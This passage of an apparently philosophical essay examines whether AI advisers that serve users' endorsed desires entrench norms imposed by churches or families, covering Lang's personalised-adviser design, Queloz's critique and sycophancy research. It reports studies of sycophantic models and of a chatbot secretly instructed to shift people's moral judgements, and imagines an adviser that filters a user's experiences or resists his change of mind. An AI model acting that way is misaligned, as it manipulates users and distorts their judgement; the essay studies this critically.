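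Gorsuch also argued that, on Colorado's reasoning, a state could have banned counsellors from affirming homosexuality when psychiatrists classed it as a disorder. This is a good reason to keep states from fixing one professional view in law, but a much weaker reason for a counsellor or a software company to ignore the best current evidence when deciding what help to offer.

The opinion hardly discusses religion, and The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, noted that the word does not seem to appear in it. But in the question she asked the justices to decide, printed in the Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar* (2025), Chiles stressed that many clients seek her out because of their faith, and she called the sessions "consensual conversations". Since the law covered only minors, some of those clients depend on parents who may share that faith or insist on it. The American Psychological Association's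 task force had recommended that therapists at least obtain the young person's assent.

The case went back to the lower courts. In June, The Gazette (2026) reported that a district judge had asked the two sides whether they could agree on a preliminary injunction. Colorado's legislature had rewritten the ban in May to comply with the ruling. According to The Trevor Project's *Colorado Passes New Law to Protect LGBTQ+ People* (2026), the new law also gives former clients more time to sue for malpractice. Gayety, a news site, reported that the governor signed it. Malpractice suits raise the question of benefit again, because the former client has to prove an injury and show that the counsellor caused it.

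### Feeling addicted to pornography

A believer's disapproval of a desire can also affect how he describes it. The psychologist Joshua Grubbs and his colleagues have studied this in people who say they are addicted to pornography. They use the term "moral incongruence" for the conflict someone feels when he does what he believes is wrong, and ask how much of feeling addicted comes from that conflict and how much from the amount of pornography he watches.

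*Transgression as Addiction* (2015) surveyed two groups of students (331 and 97 people) and 208 adults online about pornography. More religious participants were more likely to feel addicted, even after accounting for how much they watched, and in the student samples moral disapproval statistically accounted for the link. Among students who watched any pornography, the religious ones watched about as much as the others. When Grubbs's team pooled the available research in 2019, moral incongruence (disapproving of pornography while using it) was a much better predictor of people's belief that they had a problem than the amount they used.

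But the amount of use matters as well. In the team's nationally representative survey of 2,075 American adults, also published in 2019, 11 per cent of men and 3 per cent of women agreed at least somewhat that they were addicted. Heavier use and greater moral incongruence were both among the main predictors. Some people who call themselves addicted have lost control, while others watch occasionally and are horrified by it. Under the World Health Organization's current classification of diseases, distress that comes entirely from moral disapproval is not enough for a diagnosis of compulsive sexual behaviour disorder.

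An assistant should therefore hesitate to treat a user who says "I'm addicted, keep me away from it" like the man giving up painkillers. It could ask how often the user watches, whether he has tried to stop and what harm it has done him. If he watches twice a year and the only harm is guilt, addiction is probably the wrong word.

His disapproval may still be entirely his own. A vegetarian who eats bacon twice a year and feels terrible about it is also morally incongruent, but few people would say that her real problem is her objection to eating meat. Grubbs's research helps to explain why people feel addicted, but it doesn't settle whether someone should change his behaviour or his belief.

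### Letting someone else see the screen

Some people who want to stop watching pornography install accountability software. Covenant Eyes, a well-known American example, takes frequent screenshots and uses image recognition to look for explicit material. It then sends a report, with the images blurred, to someone the user has named as an "ally", who may be a friend, spouse, parent or pastor. Other products log the websites and search terms a person uses. Uninstalling accountability software usually alerts the ally too.

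Its users sensibly argue that secrecy keeps the habit going, and that knowing a friend will see the report is often enough to make them put the phone down. They chose the friend and can choose another. They are much like the people who set themselves screen-time limits that were hard to override, except that they rely on a person instead of a timer. Before he became Speaker of the US House of Representatives, Mike Johnson described how he and his 17-year-old son received each other's reports, and he was proud that his son's was clean. Their arrangement is unusually even-handed because the father is monitored too, though a teenager may find it harder than his father to opt out.

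The same program works very differently when the ally has power over the user. A former member of Gracepoint, an American church, told *Wired* in 2022 that soon after he came out as gay, a church leader asked him to install Covenant Eyes. Within weeks the leader was emailing him about things he had looked at. A wife may make the software a condition of staying in the marriage, and a parent may put it on a child's phone. These cases are not equally bad. A wife whose husband has lied to her for years has a reasonable complaint, and parents are entitled to supervise a ten-year-old. But in all of these cases, the user may have the software without wanting it.

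A developer could learn more from how the arrangement was set up than from the reports. It matters who suggested the software, whether the user picked the ally, and what would happen if he removed the software. The screenshots it collects would look the same whether he wanted its help or dreaded every report. They may also reveal much more than pornography, such as a search for a gay-friendly church.

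### Disciplines people are glad to keep

A woman fasting for Ramadan asks her assistant to stop suggesting places for lunch. At two in the afternoon she is hungry and asks for a sandwich shop. If the assistant reminds her of the fast, she may well be grateful. She learned to fast from her family, her friends would notice if she stopped, and she would feel guilty about giving in. It would be insulting to conclude from this that her fast is merely imposed on her by other people, yet the believer could say all the same things about his wish to be rid of his attraction.

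Psychologists have some evidence that these two kinds of religious commitment relate differently to mental health. In 1993 Richard Ryan, Scott Rigby and Kristi King asked Christians why they prayed, went to church and shared their faith. Those who did so because they valued it tended to have better mental health, while those who did so out of guilt or fear of disapproval tended to have worse. Research on sexual minorities fits this pattern. Lefevor and colleagues cite meta-analyses in which being religious is mostly associated with better health and wishing to be exclusively heterosexual with worse, so religion itself doesn't seem to be what hurts people.

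Some gay believers commit themselves to celibacy, a discipline as demanding as any fast. The American Psychological Association's task force found that this worked for only a minority of those who tried it in the studies, and not always for long, and that it had both good and bad effects on their mental health. Those for whom it works deserve the same help as the woman who is fasting. An assistant could help them without treating them as victims, for example by suggesting friends to call on a lonely evening or finding a community of others who have made the same choice.

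The cases differ in what each person is trying to change. The fasting woman wants to act differently for a month and doesn't expect to stop feeling hungry, which many people think is part of the point of fasting. The celibate believer also aims to control what he does. Someone in a change programme is trying to remove the attraction itself, and the evidence suggests he is unlikely to succeed. He may also judge himself for each failure, whereas the woman can make up a missed day later.

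How people arrived at their commitment may matter too. In interviews with Latter-day Saints who had been through change therapy, Lee Beckstead and Susan Morrow found that the most satisfied had questioned the authorities they grew up with, wavered, and then settled on a life that fit their own priorities. Some of them identified as gay, some as "ex-gay", and some used no label. The study was qualitative and limited to one church, but it suggests that the outcome alone is little evidence of whether a person has made that life their own.

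Several other features are much less useful for telling the groups apart:

- **Sincerity.** Tozer and Hayes proposed that people whose faith is an end in itself may be more drawn to change efforts than people who treat it as a search.
- **Where the belief came from.** Both groups usually learned it from parents and clergy.
- **Feeling glad of the help.** Many people in ex-gay groups were relieved and grateful too, at least for a while.

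These are also differences between groups, and individual members may not fit them. A man in a change programme may have thought everything through, and a woman may keep the fast only because her brother checks the kitchen.

### What chatbots tell believers

Most people who try to change their sexual orientation do it without a therapist. Lefevor and colleagues report that individual effort, attempts at personal righteousness and church counselling are all more common than therapy. People now take private struggles like these to chatbots, often at night and without telling anyone they know.

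There seems to be no published test of how the leading assistants advise someone torn between faith and sexuality. The closest research is a more general 2024 study, in which Zilin Ma and colleagues interviewed 31 people, 18 of them LGBTQ+, who had used chatbots for emotional support. Users valued having a safe place to talk and rehearse coming out, but the advice often overlooked their circumstances. One chatbot suggested that a user facing homophobia at work should quit, without considering the consequences. A chatbot that casually told the believer to leave his church would make a similar mistake. Telling him to pray harder would be worse, because many people have blamed themselves when that failed.

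A useful test would give an assistant three versions of a message from the same believer. In the first he asks for help to stop being attracted to men, in the second he asks for help to stay celibate, and in the third he says only that he is miserable. Testers could check whether the assistant tells him in the first case that such efforts rarely work, helps him in the second without arguing, and asks him in the third what he wants before suggesting anything. An assistant could pass without deciding whether any of these desires was imposed, because trying to change his attraction is unlikely to work wherever the wish came from. The second case is harder to judge, since if his pastor reads his messages, his request may look exactly like one from a man who chose celibacy freely.

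## How deferring to endorsement could enforce and entrench outside pressure

An AI adviser that remembers what a believer said he wanted, and works towards it for months, could influence him far more than a single chatbot answer, which he may soon forget. According to premise 3 of the objection, siding with an imposed endorsement advances other people's norm against the person. According to the entrenchment claim, it also makes the norm harder to drop. Both claims are hard to judge without a specific design to consider.

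### An adviser with two models of its user

The Oxford philosopher Benjamin Lang works out such a design in some detail in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (2025). He distinguishes generic AI advisers, which apply one creed such as utilitarianism or Calvinism to everybody, from personalised ones, which help each user live better by that user's own standards. He prefers personalised advisers because people have little reason to adopt an adviser whose values they don't share, and because general principles are not much help to someone deciding how to care for a dying parent. He also wants an adviser that leaves room for people to change, whereas a generic one would answer a user's growing doubts with the same arguments for years.

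The personalised adviser first learns about its user, which it might do through questionnaires and interviews, and perhaps also from search history, purchases or fitness-tracker data. Lang favours a mixture, because an adviser that relied on testimony alone could be misled by users who deceive it or don't know themselves well. The adviser then builds two models, one of the user at present and one of the aspirational self, the person the user wishes to be. When the user asks for advice, it gives the answer that it predicts is most likely to narrow the gap between the two. If a generous host offers meat to a user whose aspirational self is a strict vegetarian, the adviser would presumably suggest a polite way to decline.

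A dieter's aspirational self might weigh twenty pounds less and have no desire for cake. Lang uses weight loss as an example, and points out that the model should include how the user wants to lose the weight, since someone may want to lose twenty pounds but not in a month by any means necessary. This is a sensible protection against an adviser that pursues the dieter's goal too harshly, but it doesn't help if the goal was never really the dieter's own.

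### When the user rejects the advice

Sometimes a user will reply that they don't want to be the aspirational self in the adviser's answer. Lang thinks there are three possible explanations, unless the user and the adviser have misunderstood each other. Suppose the dieter tells the adviser, "I don't care about being thin."

| Explanation | What it would mean for the dieter | What the adviser should do |
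|---|---|---|
| Faulty model | They never cared. They wanted lower blood pressure, and the adviser misread them. | Correct the model |
| Real change of values | They cared last year and have stopped. | Update the model |
| Weakness of will or self-ignorance | They still care, but they want the cake and would rather not feel like a failure. | Keep the model and talk it over |

An adviser that accepts whatever the user says today, which Lang calls "chasing the horizon", will go along with every excuse. One that sticks to the values the user started with, which he calls "dropping anchor", will hold people to ambitions they have outgrown. He calls the difficulty of choosing between these the Anchoring Problem. A faulty model of the user is fairly easy to recognise, because an honest user will say "I never wanted that" instead of "I no longer want that". But he admits that in the hardest cases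 a real change of values and an excuse can sound so alike that telling them apart by conversation seems almost hopeless.

Lang borrows an account of weakness of will from the philosopher Agnes Callard, in which a weak-willed person has two ways of seeing what matters and can't weigh one against the other because each shuts the other out. When an aspiring vegetarian thinks about the ethics of meat, its taste doesn't count as a consideration, though at dinner it counts for a great deal. Her ethical outlook is dominant because she has deliberated and endorsed it. The other outlook is subordinate, even though it supplies the reason she acts on. Lang recommends that the adviser support the dominant outlook by default, without treating it as beyond challenge, because the user has endorsed it, it often has a long history and a place in her identity, and she aspires to live up to it.

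A norm that someone absorbed in childhood is likely to meet all of these conditions. Lang does allow for exceptions in which the subordinate outlook is a new aspiration that the person can't yet put into words. He mentions that this could explain inverse akrasia, with Huck as the example.

His safeguard is what he calls co-reasoning, in which the adviser and the user must give each other reasons. The adviser contributes its memory and its ability to find patterns, and the user contributes introspection and knowledge of what is going on in their life. If a user held a value last month, the adviser assumes they still hold it unless something has changed. The user has to make a stronger case for a change that is abrupt, large and poorly explained than for a small one with an obvious cause. The adviser can't veto or coerce, but it won't revise its models until the user has made that case. If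 the conversation settles nothing, the adviser leaves the models as they are and waits for more evidence. Users only have to show that they really have changed their minds, not that their new values are better.

### The believer changes his mind

Suppose the believer set up an adviser of this kind two years ago and told it that he wanted to be a faithful member of his church and to be free of his attraction to men. Now a male colleague has asked him to dinner, and he wants help with a reply. The adviser drafts a kind refusal and suggests an evening with friends from church. The believer writes back that he is no longer sure going would be wrong.

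Lang lists questions that the adviser might ask a utilitarian who has begun to find utilitarianism too demanding, and they apply easily to the believer. Did he use to think it was wrong? He did, so the model was not faulty. What did he feel when he read the draft? He felt relieved for a moment, then sick with guilt about wanting to go. Why does the rule no longer seem right? He has no argument, but he is tired of being alone and he likes this man. Has the rule seemed too hard before, and did he manage to keep it? It has many times, and he kept it. By its own standards, an adviser reading these answers would have good reason to conclude that he is having a weak moment.

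The guilt is particularly misleading. Lang suggests that cognitive dissonance, or a sense of having betrayed one's integrity, is evidence of weakness of will, while feeling estranged from the old aspiration is evidence of a real change. He treats this as a clue that can be outweighed by other evidence, and cites Huck as a warning. But people also feel guilty when they are giving up a norm they have internalised, as in Watson's divorce example, so the believer may feel both guilty and estranged on the same evening.

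How strongly the believer's guilt suggests a lapse depends on how common guilt is among people who really have changed their minds. Suppose, for illustration, that the adviser starts out thinking a lapse and a real change are equally likely, and that nine in ten lapses come with guilt. If only two in ten real changes do, his guilt raises the probability of a lapse to 82 per cent. If eight in ten do, which is easy to imagine among people from strict churches, it raises the probability only to 53 per cent. An adviser that learned how to interpret guilt from lapsed vegetarians would be far too confident that the believer had lapsed.

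Lang also wants advisers to be suspicious of users who move from "I find it intolerably hard to live this way" to "this way of living asks too much", because living up to one's values often feels unbearable at the time. He is right about many resolutions, including the one about painkillers, which will seem excessive every Friday night. But the believer agreed to his rule before he knew what ten years alone would be like, and the hardship is a large part of what he has learned since.

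The rule also puts the burden of proof on changes of mind. The believer has to explain his doubts, but nobody asked him to explain the aspiration when he first typed it in. This favours whichever value the adviser recorded first, religious or not. If he had started out content to be gay and later said he wanted to be rid of the attraction, he would have faced the same questions. But parents and churches usually reach people many years before any software does, so the values the adviser records first will often be the ones they taught.

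Some burden of proof on sudden changes is hard to avoid, since without one the adviser would be useless to the man giving up painkillers. Lang could also say that co-reasoning puts every value under scrutiny, including those the user came with, and he does expect self-examination to shorten the life of bad values. However, the questions he describes begin with a discrepancy, so the adviser has nothing to ask someone who obeys the norm in thought and deed. If someone lapses, there is a discrepancy to discuss, but because the adviser favours the dominant outlook by default, the conversation is likely to be about how to follow the norm better. The adviser could instead ask for reasons when a user states an aspiration as well as when they drop it. That would remove much of the imbalance, though a woman who wants help keeping her Ramadan fast might reasonably resent being questioned about it.

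Premise 3 seemed earlier to assume, without argument, that a person's request represents them better than their endorsement does. That difficulty remains while the believer wholeheartedly condemns his attraction, and a defender of the adviser can say that it is serving him. Once he begins to doubt, the premise needs much less support. He wants to go to dinner and is no longer convinced that he shouldn't, so the main remaining reason to discourage him is the record of what he used to think. An adviser that keeps suggesting evenings with church friends until he has proved his case is advancing his church's norm against both his desire and his present, unsettled judgement. It can't stop him from going, and a confident man might ignore it.

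### An adviser that listens only to the user

In *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas*, a commentary on Lang's article, Matthieu Queloz (2025) raises a more political objection. He starts from the "liberalism of fear", a view associated with the political theorist Judith Shklar, which holds that liberal societies should care more about preventing the worst abuses of power than about achieving the greatest good. He argues that personalised advisers risk stabilising domination because they present structural injustices as aspirational challenges for individuals.

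The mother whose town has no nursery places illustrates his point. If she tells the adviser that she wishes she could be content at home, it might try to close the gap between how she feels and how she wishes she felt, perhaps by suggesting that she keep a gratitude diary or follow fewer old colleagues online. This could make her feel better, but the adviser would be treating the shortage of nursery places as a problem with her attitude. It would have no particular reason to mention that six other women on her street have the same problem.

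Queloz proposes three political constraints:

- **The priority of non-domination.** Preventing people from using an adviser to control someone else comes before making it better at serving aspirations.
- **The public contestability of operative norms.** People should be able to challenge the norms an adviser works by. In Lang's design, these would presumably include the default support for the dominant outlook.
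- **The recognition of non-personalisable civic burdens.** Some burdens belong to citizens together, and an adviser shouldn't recast them as one user's project. The nursery shortage is a plausible example.

Lang (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, answers the charge of domination by saying that his adviser takes in nothing from third parties. It has a "single intake valve" that admits only what the user says or supplies as data. Developers would still have to build in some basic commitments, such as rules of logic and a theory of how values change, and Lang suggests that they may need to disclose these. He says that making sure a company or a state builds the adviser this way is a separate and tricky matter.

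If the valve works, it prevents one kind of interference well: a company can't quietly add its sponsors' values, and the believer's pastor can't send the adviser instructions. But the pastor can still influence the adviser through the believer, whom he has been talking to since childhood and who now reports the pastor's rule as something he wants himself. Lang says that the user remains "informationally porous", exchanging ideas and influence with the world outside the chat. He means this as reassurance that the adviser won't be the only voice in someone's life, but the same exchange lets outside pressure shape what the user tells the adviser. Data from the user's devices has the same weakness. If a man's accountability software reports to his pastor, his browsing history will look like evidence of conviction even if he only wants to avoid being reported.

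Queloz also doubted that the two parties to co-reasoning are equals, because the adviser remembers everything. In a passage Lang quotes, Queloz imagines the adviser telling a user that "you felt differently on these 132 prior occasions". Lang agrees that this would be hard to resist, but thinks it should be, because people ought to find overwhelming evidence hard to resist. He compares it to hearing the same thing from thirty of your closest friends and relatives, or finding the same pattern in your own diary.

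That seems right for a vegetarian who has talked herself into eating a steak. The comparison is less reassuring for the believer, whose thirty closest friends and relatives mostly belong to his congregation. The 132 occasions are good evidence that he held the view for a long time, which he doesn't deny. They are much weaker evidence about whether he is changing his mind now, because every change of mind begins as an exception to a long record. They also aren't independent of each other if he spent all of them in the same congregation.

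Lang accepts that preventing domination should come before serving aspirations, and he supports public contestability, with reservations about how much "democratic control" Queloz wants. He resists the third constraint, arguing that an adviser that pushed Shklar's politics on its users would no longer be personalised, and that whether someone sees a problem as political or private depends on their own values. A user seeking non-attachment may regard oppression as a psychological obstacle, while another may use the adviser to become more politically aware. This is true but incomplete, because people can learn from others to see a shared problem as a private failing. If a wife has learned to see her unhappiness in her marriage as a fault in her character, a faithfully personalised adviser will start from that belief.

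Concern about AI that serves compromised preferences predates both papers. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, written before chat assistants were in wide use, considered six things an AI system might align with: instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. He objected to revealed preferences, those shown by behaviour, partly because preferences are adaptive. He quoted Amartya Sen on people who reconcile themselves to deprivation after a life with few opportunities, and warned that an AI serving such preferences could act on data that "reflects entrenched discrimination". He thought that adding people's stated intentions would not solve the problem.

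Gabriel next considered what people would want if they were rational and informed, which is close to what they would endorse on reflection. He thought this might be closer to their authentic preferences, but noted that a fully informed person can still have any goal, including a self-destructive one. He was thinking of people who want too little, whereas the adviser has recorded the believer's desire as the fault to correct.

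### A toy model of entrenchment

The discussion so far covers only what the adviser does on one evening. Its advice could also make a norm harder to drop, as the following model illustrates. All the model's numbers are made up, so its results are not estimates.

Let *e* be the strength of the believer's endorsement of his church's rule, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Each week, pressure from his family and church closes 5 per cent of the remaining distance to 1. Each contrary experience, such as a good evening with his colleague or with a happy gay couple, removes 10 per cent of the endorsement he has. With *k* contrary experiences a week,

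weekly change in *e* = 0.05(1 − *e*) − 0.10*ke*

His endorsement stops changing when the two terms are equal, at *e* = 1/(1 + 2*k*). With one contrary experience a week (*k* = 1), it settles at 1/3. Suppose the adviser now helps him decline invitations and leaves certain films out of its suggestions, preventing three in four of these experiences. Then *k* falls to 0.25 and his endorsement settles at 2/3, even though his family and church are pressing no harder than before and the adviser has given him no arguments.

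| Contrary experiences per week (*k*) | Where endorsement settles | Weeks for endorsement to halve if the pressure stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | About 7 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | About 14 |
| 0.25 | 0.67 | About 27 |
| 0 | 1.00 | It never does |

The last column is a closer measure of entrenchment. If the believer moved to another city and his family and church left him alone, his endorsement would halve in about seven weeks without the adviser's filtering and in about six months with it.

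An adviser that defers to endorsement would probably not filter at a constant rate, though. Suppose it blocks three in four contrary experiences when *e* is above 1/2, and none when *e* is lower. A man who starts at 0.6 then drifts up to 2/3, and a man who starts at 0.4 drifts down to 1/3, even if they have the same family, church and invitations. The adviser turns a modest difference in how they felt when they installed it into a lasting one.

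The same arithmetic describes recovery from addiction. Here *e* is the resolve of the man giving up painkillers, the pressure comes from his sister and his support group, and the contrary experiences are evenings with old friends who still use the pills and seem fine. An assistant that kept him away from three in four of those evenings would double the level at which his resolve settles, which would please his sister. The model therefore illustrates entrenchment but not harm, because the same equation applies to both men.

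It also assumes that contrary experiences weaken an endorsement, but they don't always. The dieter responds to each lapse with a stricter resolution. Help can also create contrary experiences as well as prevent them. Lang, drawing on John Stuart Mill, argues that people give up a value more decisively if they have taken it seriously and been disappointed than if they refused it from the start. If the adviser helped the believer try wholeheartedly to change, and the believer's failures raised *k* from 1 to 1.5, his endorsement would settle at 1/4, lower than with no adviser. Such disappointment may be one reason why people in the study by Lefevor and colleagues gave up trying to change.

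### What researchers have measured

No published study appears to have directly measured whether an AI assistant entrenches an imposed norm. Researchers have tested several conditions that entrenchment would require, with mixed results.

One question is whether assistants take a user's wish as given. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from eight language models with human answers to 3,027 open-ended questions from people seeking advice online. One came from a longboarder who wanted to become more fearless after some bad falls and nearly getting hit by a car. A human replied that fear was a valuable friend, while GPT-4o offered strategies for becoming more fearless. Averaged over the models, 90 per cent of replies accepted the user's framing, compared with 60 per cent of human replies. An assistant that simply answers "How do I stop wanting this?" likewise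 accepts the user's framing that the wanting is the problem.

These models are now old, and accepting someone's framing is often right, as the humans' 60 per cent suggests. *FIGS* (2026), a newer test of sycophancy, found that when replies varied in style, correct replies also had high framing scores, so the measure did not separate them from flattery.

A second group of studies tests whether agreement makes people surer of themselves. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that eleven models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI that either tended to affirm them or did not. After eight rounds of chat, those who talked to the affirming AI rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how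 right they were, and they were less willing to apologise or make amends.

So a short conversation can strengthen a conviction, in this case the participants' belief that they had behaved well. But an assistant with this habit could push the believer either way. If he writes that he went to dinner and feels terrible, an assistant that affirms actions may tell him he did nothing wrong. If he asks how to stop wanting to go, an assistant that accepts the user's framing may give him tips. On this evidence, whether an assistant weakens or reinforces his church's norm could depend on how he phrases the message.

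Believers may encounter more sycophancy than other users. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations from March and April in which people asked Claude what to do in their personal lives. An automated classifier found sycophantic behaviour in 9 per cent of them, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality. Anthropic then trained newer models on invented relationship scenarios. In a stress test on relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor, and the improvement extended to other subjects.

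However, making models less sycophantic may not remedy entrenchment. Anthropic's classifier gave a model credit for maintaining its position when challenged. The company praises Opus 4.7 for holding its ground with a user who asked whether their texts were clingy and then pushed back on the answer. The model did so partly by citing anxious thoughts that the user had described earlier. This was probably good advice. But a believer who says he no longer thinks the rule is right is also pushing back, and a model that resisted him by citing his earlier messages would be doing what Queloz warned about.

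Searching ordinary conversations for damage is unlikely to settle whether it occurs. Sharma and colleagues searched conversations with Claude for users who had ended up making value judgements untrue to their own values, and detected none. They caution that this doesn't mean it never happened. They could see only one conversation at a time and relied on signs such as a user expressing regret. If the believer asks for help living by his church's rule and gets it, the advice matches his stated values and nothing looks wrong. Any regret may come years later, in a conversation with somebody else.

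Sharma and colleagues also suggest how small distortions might compound, though they did not test this. People who act on values that aren't really theirs may end up in circumstances that reflect those values, with fewer and fewer reminders of their own. For example, a man who declines every dinner for two years will have mostly church friends. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) points to another way distortions could compound. If the effect in its title holds for users like the believer, an affirming assistant might lead him to see less of the people who would disagree with him, which means a smaller *k* in the toy model.

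The closest evidence on whether a chatbot's influence lasts comes from a small experiment in Hong Kong. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot that had been secretly instructed to change their ratings. When it argued for stricter judgement, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.1, and was 7.0 two weeks later. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one, which suggests that they hadn't noticed what it was doing.

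The chatbot always argued against the participant's starting view, so it pulled low ratings up and high ones down. But extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people rate something again, even if nobody has tried to persuade them. The comparison scenarios could hardly have revealed such a drift because their initial average, 5.4, was already near the middle, though Teng and colleagues report further analyses that ruled it out. More importantly, the chatbot was trying to persuade people, whereas an adviser like Lang's would support a view they already held. The experiment makes it more plausible that conversations with software can shift moral standards for weeks, but it doesn't show that deference does so.

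The study most like Lang's design found few effects specific to personalisation. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a model about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The model had either a profile of the participant based on a long questionnaire, a record of their earlier sessions, or no information about them. Personalisation somewhat affected what people disclosed and how they took advice. But changes in how close they felt to the model, and how competent and useful they found it, came more from repeated use than from personalisation. The profiles described participants' personalities and circumstances, not who they wished to become, and five days is a short time for desires to become entrenched.

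To test this directly, researchers would recruit people who wish they didn't have some desire and ask how strongly they hold that wish and why. They would randomly give some of them an adviser that supports the wish and others an assistant that just answers requests. Weeks after taking both away, they would give everyone the same good reasons to reconsider the wish and see who was able to. The timing is manageable, since *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) tested 124 people's moral leanings a week before the study's last conversations, held with or without a model, and again two weeks after them.

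Choosing participants is harder. Randomly assigning gay believers to an adviser that helps them fight their attraction would be difficult to defend, given what is known about such efforts. Students preparing for careers their parents chose would be a safer group. But even from a clear result, researchers would learn only whose wishes had become harder to give up. They would still have to decide which of those wishes other people had imposed.

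## Tests for whether a higher-order desire is the person's own

Philosophers have proposed several tests for telling imposed desires from a person's own. On procedural accounts, whether a desire is someone's own depends on how she formed or reviewed it, whatever its content. On substantive accounts, a desire is her own only if she also holds certain values or attitudes, such as self-respect. If one of these tests worked in ordinary conversation, premise 4 of the objection would be false, because an assistant could tell which endorsements other people had imposed. Philosophers developed most of these tests with first-order preferences in mind, such as a wife's preference for serving her husband, so applying them to higher-order desires extends them a little beyond their original purpose.

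### How the desire came about

Gerald Dworkin saw that someone else might plant a higher-order desire in a person, so he added a condition he called procedural independence. The person must have come to endorse the desire without influences that subvert her ability to reflect, such as hypnosis, manipulation, coercive persuasion or subliminal messages. Teaching, good example and obedience are all compatible with this condition. A nun can vow to obey her superiors with full procedural independence if nobody manipulated her into the vow.

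This test deals with the hypnotist who implants a volition overnight, but ordinary pressure is harder because somebody has to decide what counts as manipulation. If the student's parents were warmest when she talked about the career they had chosen, whether they subverted her reflection seems to depend on the moral question of whether parents may fairly behave like that. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, doubts that anyone can define coercion or manipulation without moral judgements. He also asks what the items on a list of such influences have in common. A defender of Dworkin could reply that clear cases are enough to make the test useful, and that an assistant could at least recognise a threat. But the assistant may not know about the threat, since families seldom make threats in writing.

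John Christman's tests depend on the person's own reaction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in his 1991 version a desire is authentic if she didn't resist its development while attending to the process, or wouldn't have resisted had she attended to it. In 2009 he replaced resistance with alienation. In this version, a desire is not authentically hers if she would judge it negatively or recoil from it after reflecting critically on how she came to have it.

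For a higher-order desire not to be her own, a person has to be alienated from the desire itself and not merely from its history. The man giving up painkillers may resent that his sister once threatened never to speak to him again, and still be glad that he wants to stop. But if the student noticed the pattern in her parents' moods, she might feel that her wish to want the career had been a way of keeping them cheerful, and reject that wish.

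Paul Benson's objection concerns the college student who feels bad because she doesn't have "the right look". She absorbed the norms of beauty so deeply that she probably wouldn't have resisted them even if she had been aware of it at the time. Enoch's starker example is a woman in a very conservative society who goes hungry so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need. She approves of this preference at every level, and reflecting on its history doesn't alienate her from it, because she reflects with the values her society gave her. The believer may be in the same position. If asked who taught him that his attraction is wrong, he may feel grateful to those people, since his church also taught him to honour his parents.

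Christman accepts much of this. He would rather count some oppressed people as autonomous than write approved values into the definition of autonomy. According to *Toward An Expressivist View of Women's Autonomy* (Martin, 2024), he calls it "dangerous" to make egalitarian relationships part of that definition. Diana Meyers also avoids judging people's desires by their content, but her response is more practical. She grants that a smoothly functioning self may still need drastic change, and describes education programmes about female genital cutting that engage women's imagination. One invited women to explore their feelings about their own sexuality, and another asked them to picture the lives of women who shared their religion but not their culture. A believer who spent time with gay members of a church that accepts them would be doing something similar. If his wish then weakened, he would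 have reason to think that his earlier reflection had been too narrow.

An assistant applying Christman's test would need an accurate history of the desire and the user's unprompted reaction to that history. Usually it has only the user's account of their upbringing, and by retelling that account it could produce the alienation it is testing for. For example, saying "So your mother was only warm when you pleased her" might turn a daughter against almost anything her mother taught her.

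### Answering to other people

Andrea Westlund looks at how a person responds to criticism now, whatever happened in her childhood. On her account, an autonomous person is disposed to hold herself answerable for her commitments to people who don't share them. She imagines two fundamentalist women who both accept a subordinate place. Westlund counts only one as autonomous in her commitment, the woman who takes up other people's criticisms and responds to them, even though they don't convince her.

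Hill's Deferential Wife fails the test because she can't give good reasons for ranking her husband's preferences above her own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Moral Psychology* contrasts her with another of Westlund's characters, an extreme anti-feminist who is just as deferential. This woman might say that the Bible tells wives to submit. She passes if she engages properly with questions about that, even if her questioner thinks her reasons are terrible, but she fails if she has only pat answers.

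This test suits a chat assistant best. The assistant can ask a user why she holds a commitment and raise a difficulty with it, and she doesn't have to win the argument or describe her childhood.

However, Natalie Stoljar points out that the college student with the beauty regime would pass Westlund's test, because the student believes that the fashion industry's norms apply to her and can explain what she does in terms of them. People who have thoroughly embraced an oppressive norm often have the confidence to defend it. Westlund could reasonably accept this result in a theory of self-government, but it means that someone can pass the test with a desire that began as pressure and that she has never examined from outside.

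It is also possible to make the opposite mistake and doubt that a desire is the person's own because they can't defend it well. At two in the morning, the man giving up painkillers may have no defence of his resolve except "I can't go through that again." Westlund partly allows for this, because people may show the disposition she requires "in one way or another", not only through eloquence. But an assistant has to infer that disposition from a few typed replies. Churches and families that expect challenges teach their members how to answer them, and a reply that was memorised, or written by another chatbot, can look exactly like a considered one.

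### Would better information change it?

Some readers of the blog post about Mimi and Larry thought that Larry only wants to do what is right and is mistaken about what that is. Their reply suggests testing whether a higher-order desire would survive if the person had true beliefs. Mimi's wish to be rid of her craving probably would, because heroin does damage her health and friendships. Larry's wish would disappear once his mistake was corrected.

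One defender of this reply compared Larry to someone from a culture that reveres prime numbers, whose parents taught him that 11 isn't prime, and who feels guilty about liking heaps of 11 pebbles. Once he learns the arithmetic, he has no reason to feel guilty. Another reader answered that Larry's parents could tell a similar story, in which their son likes heaps of 9 pebbles and his friends have persuaded him that 9 is prime. Anyone can check by division whether a number is prime, but Larry and his parents have no comparable procedure that both would accept.

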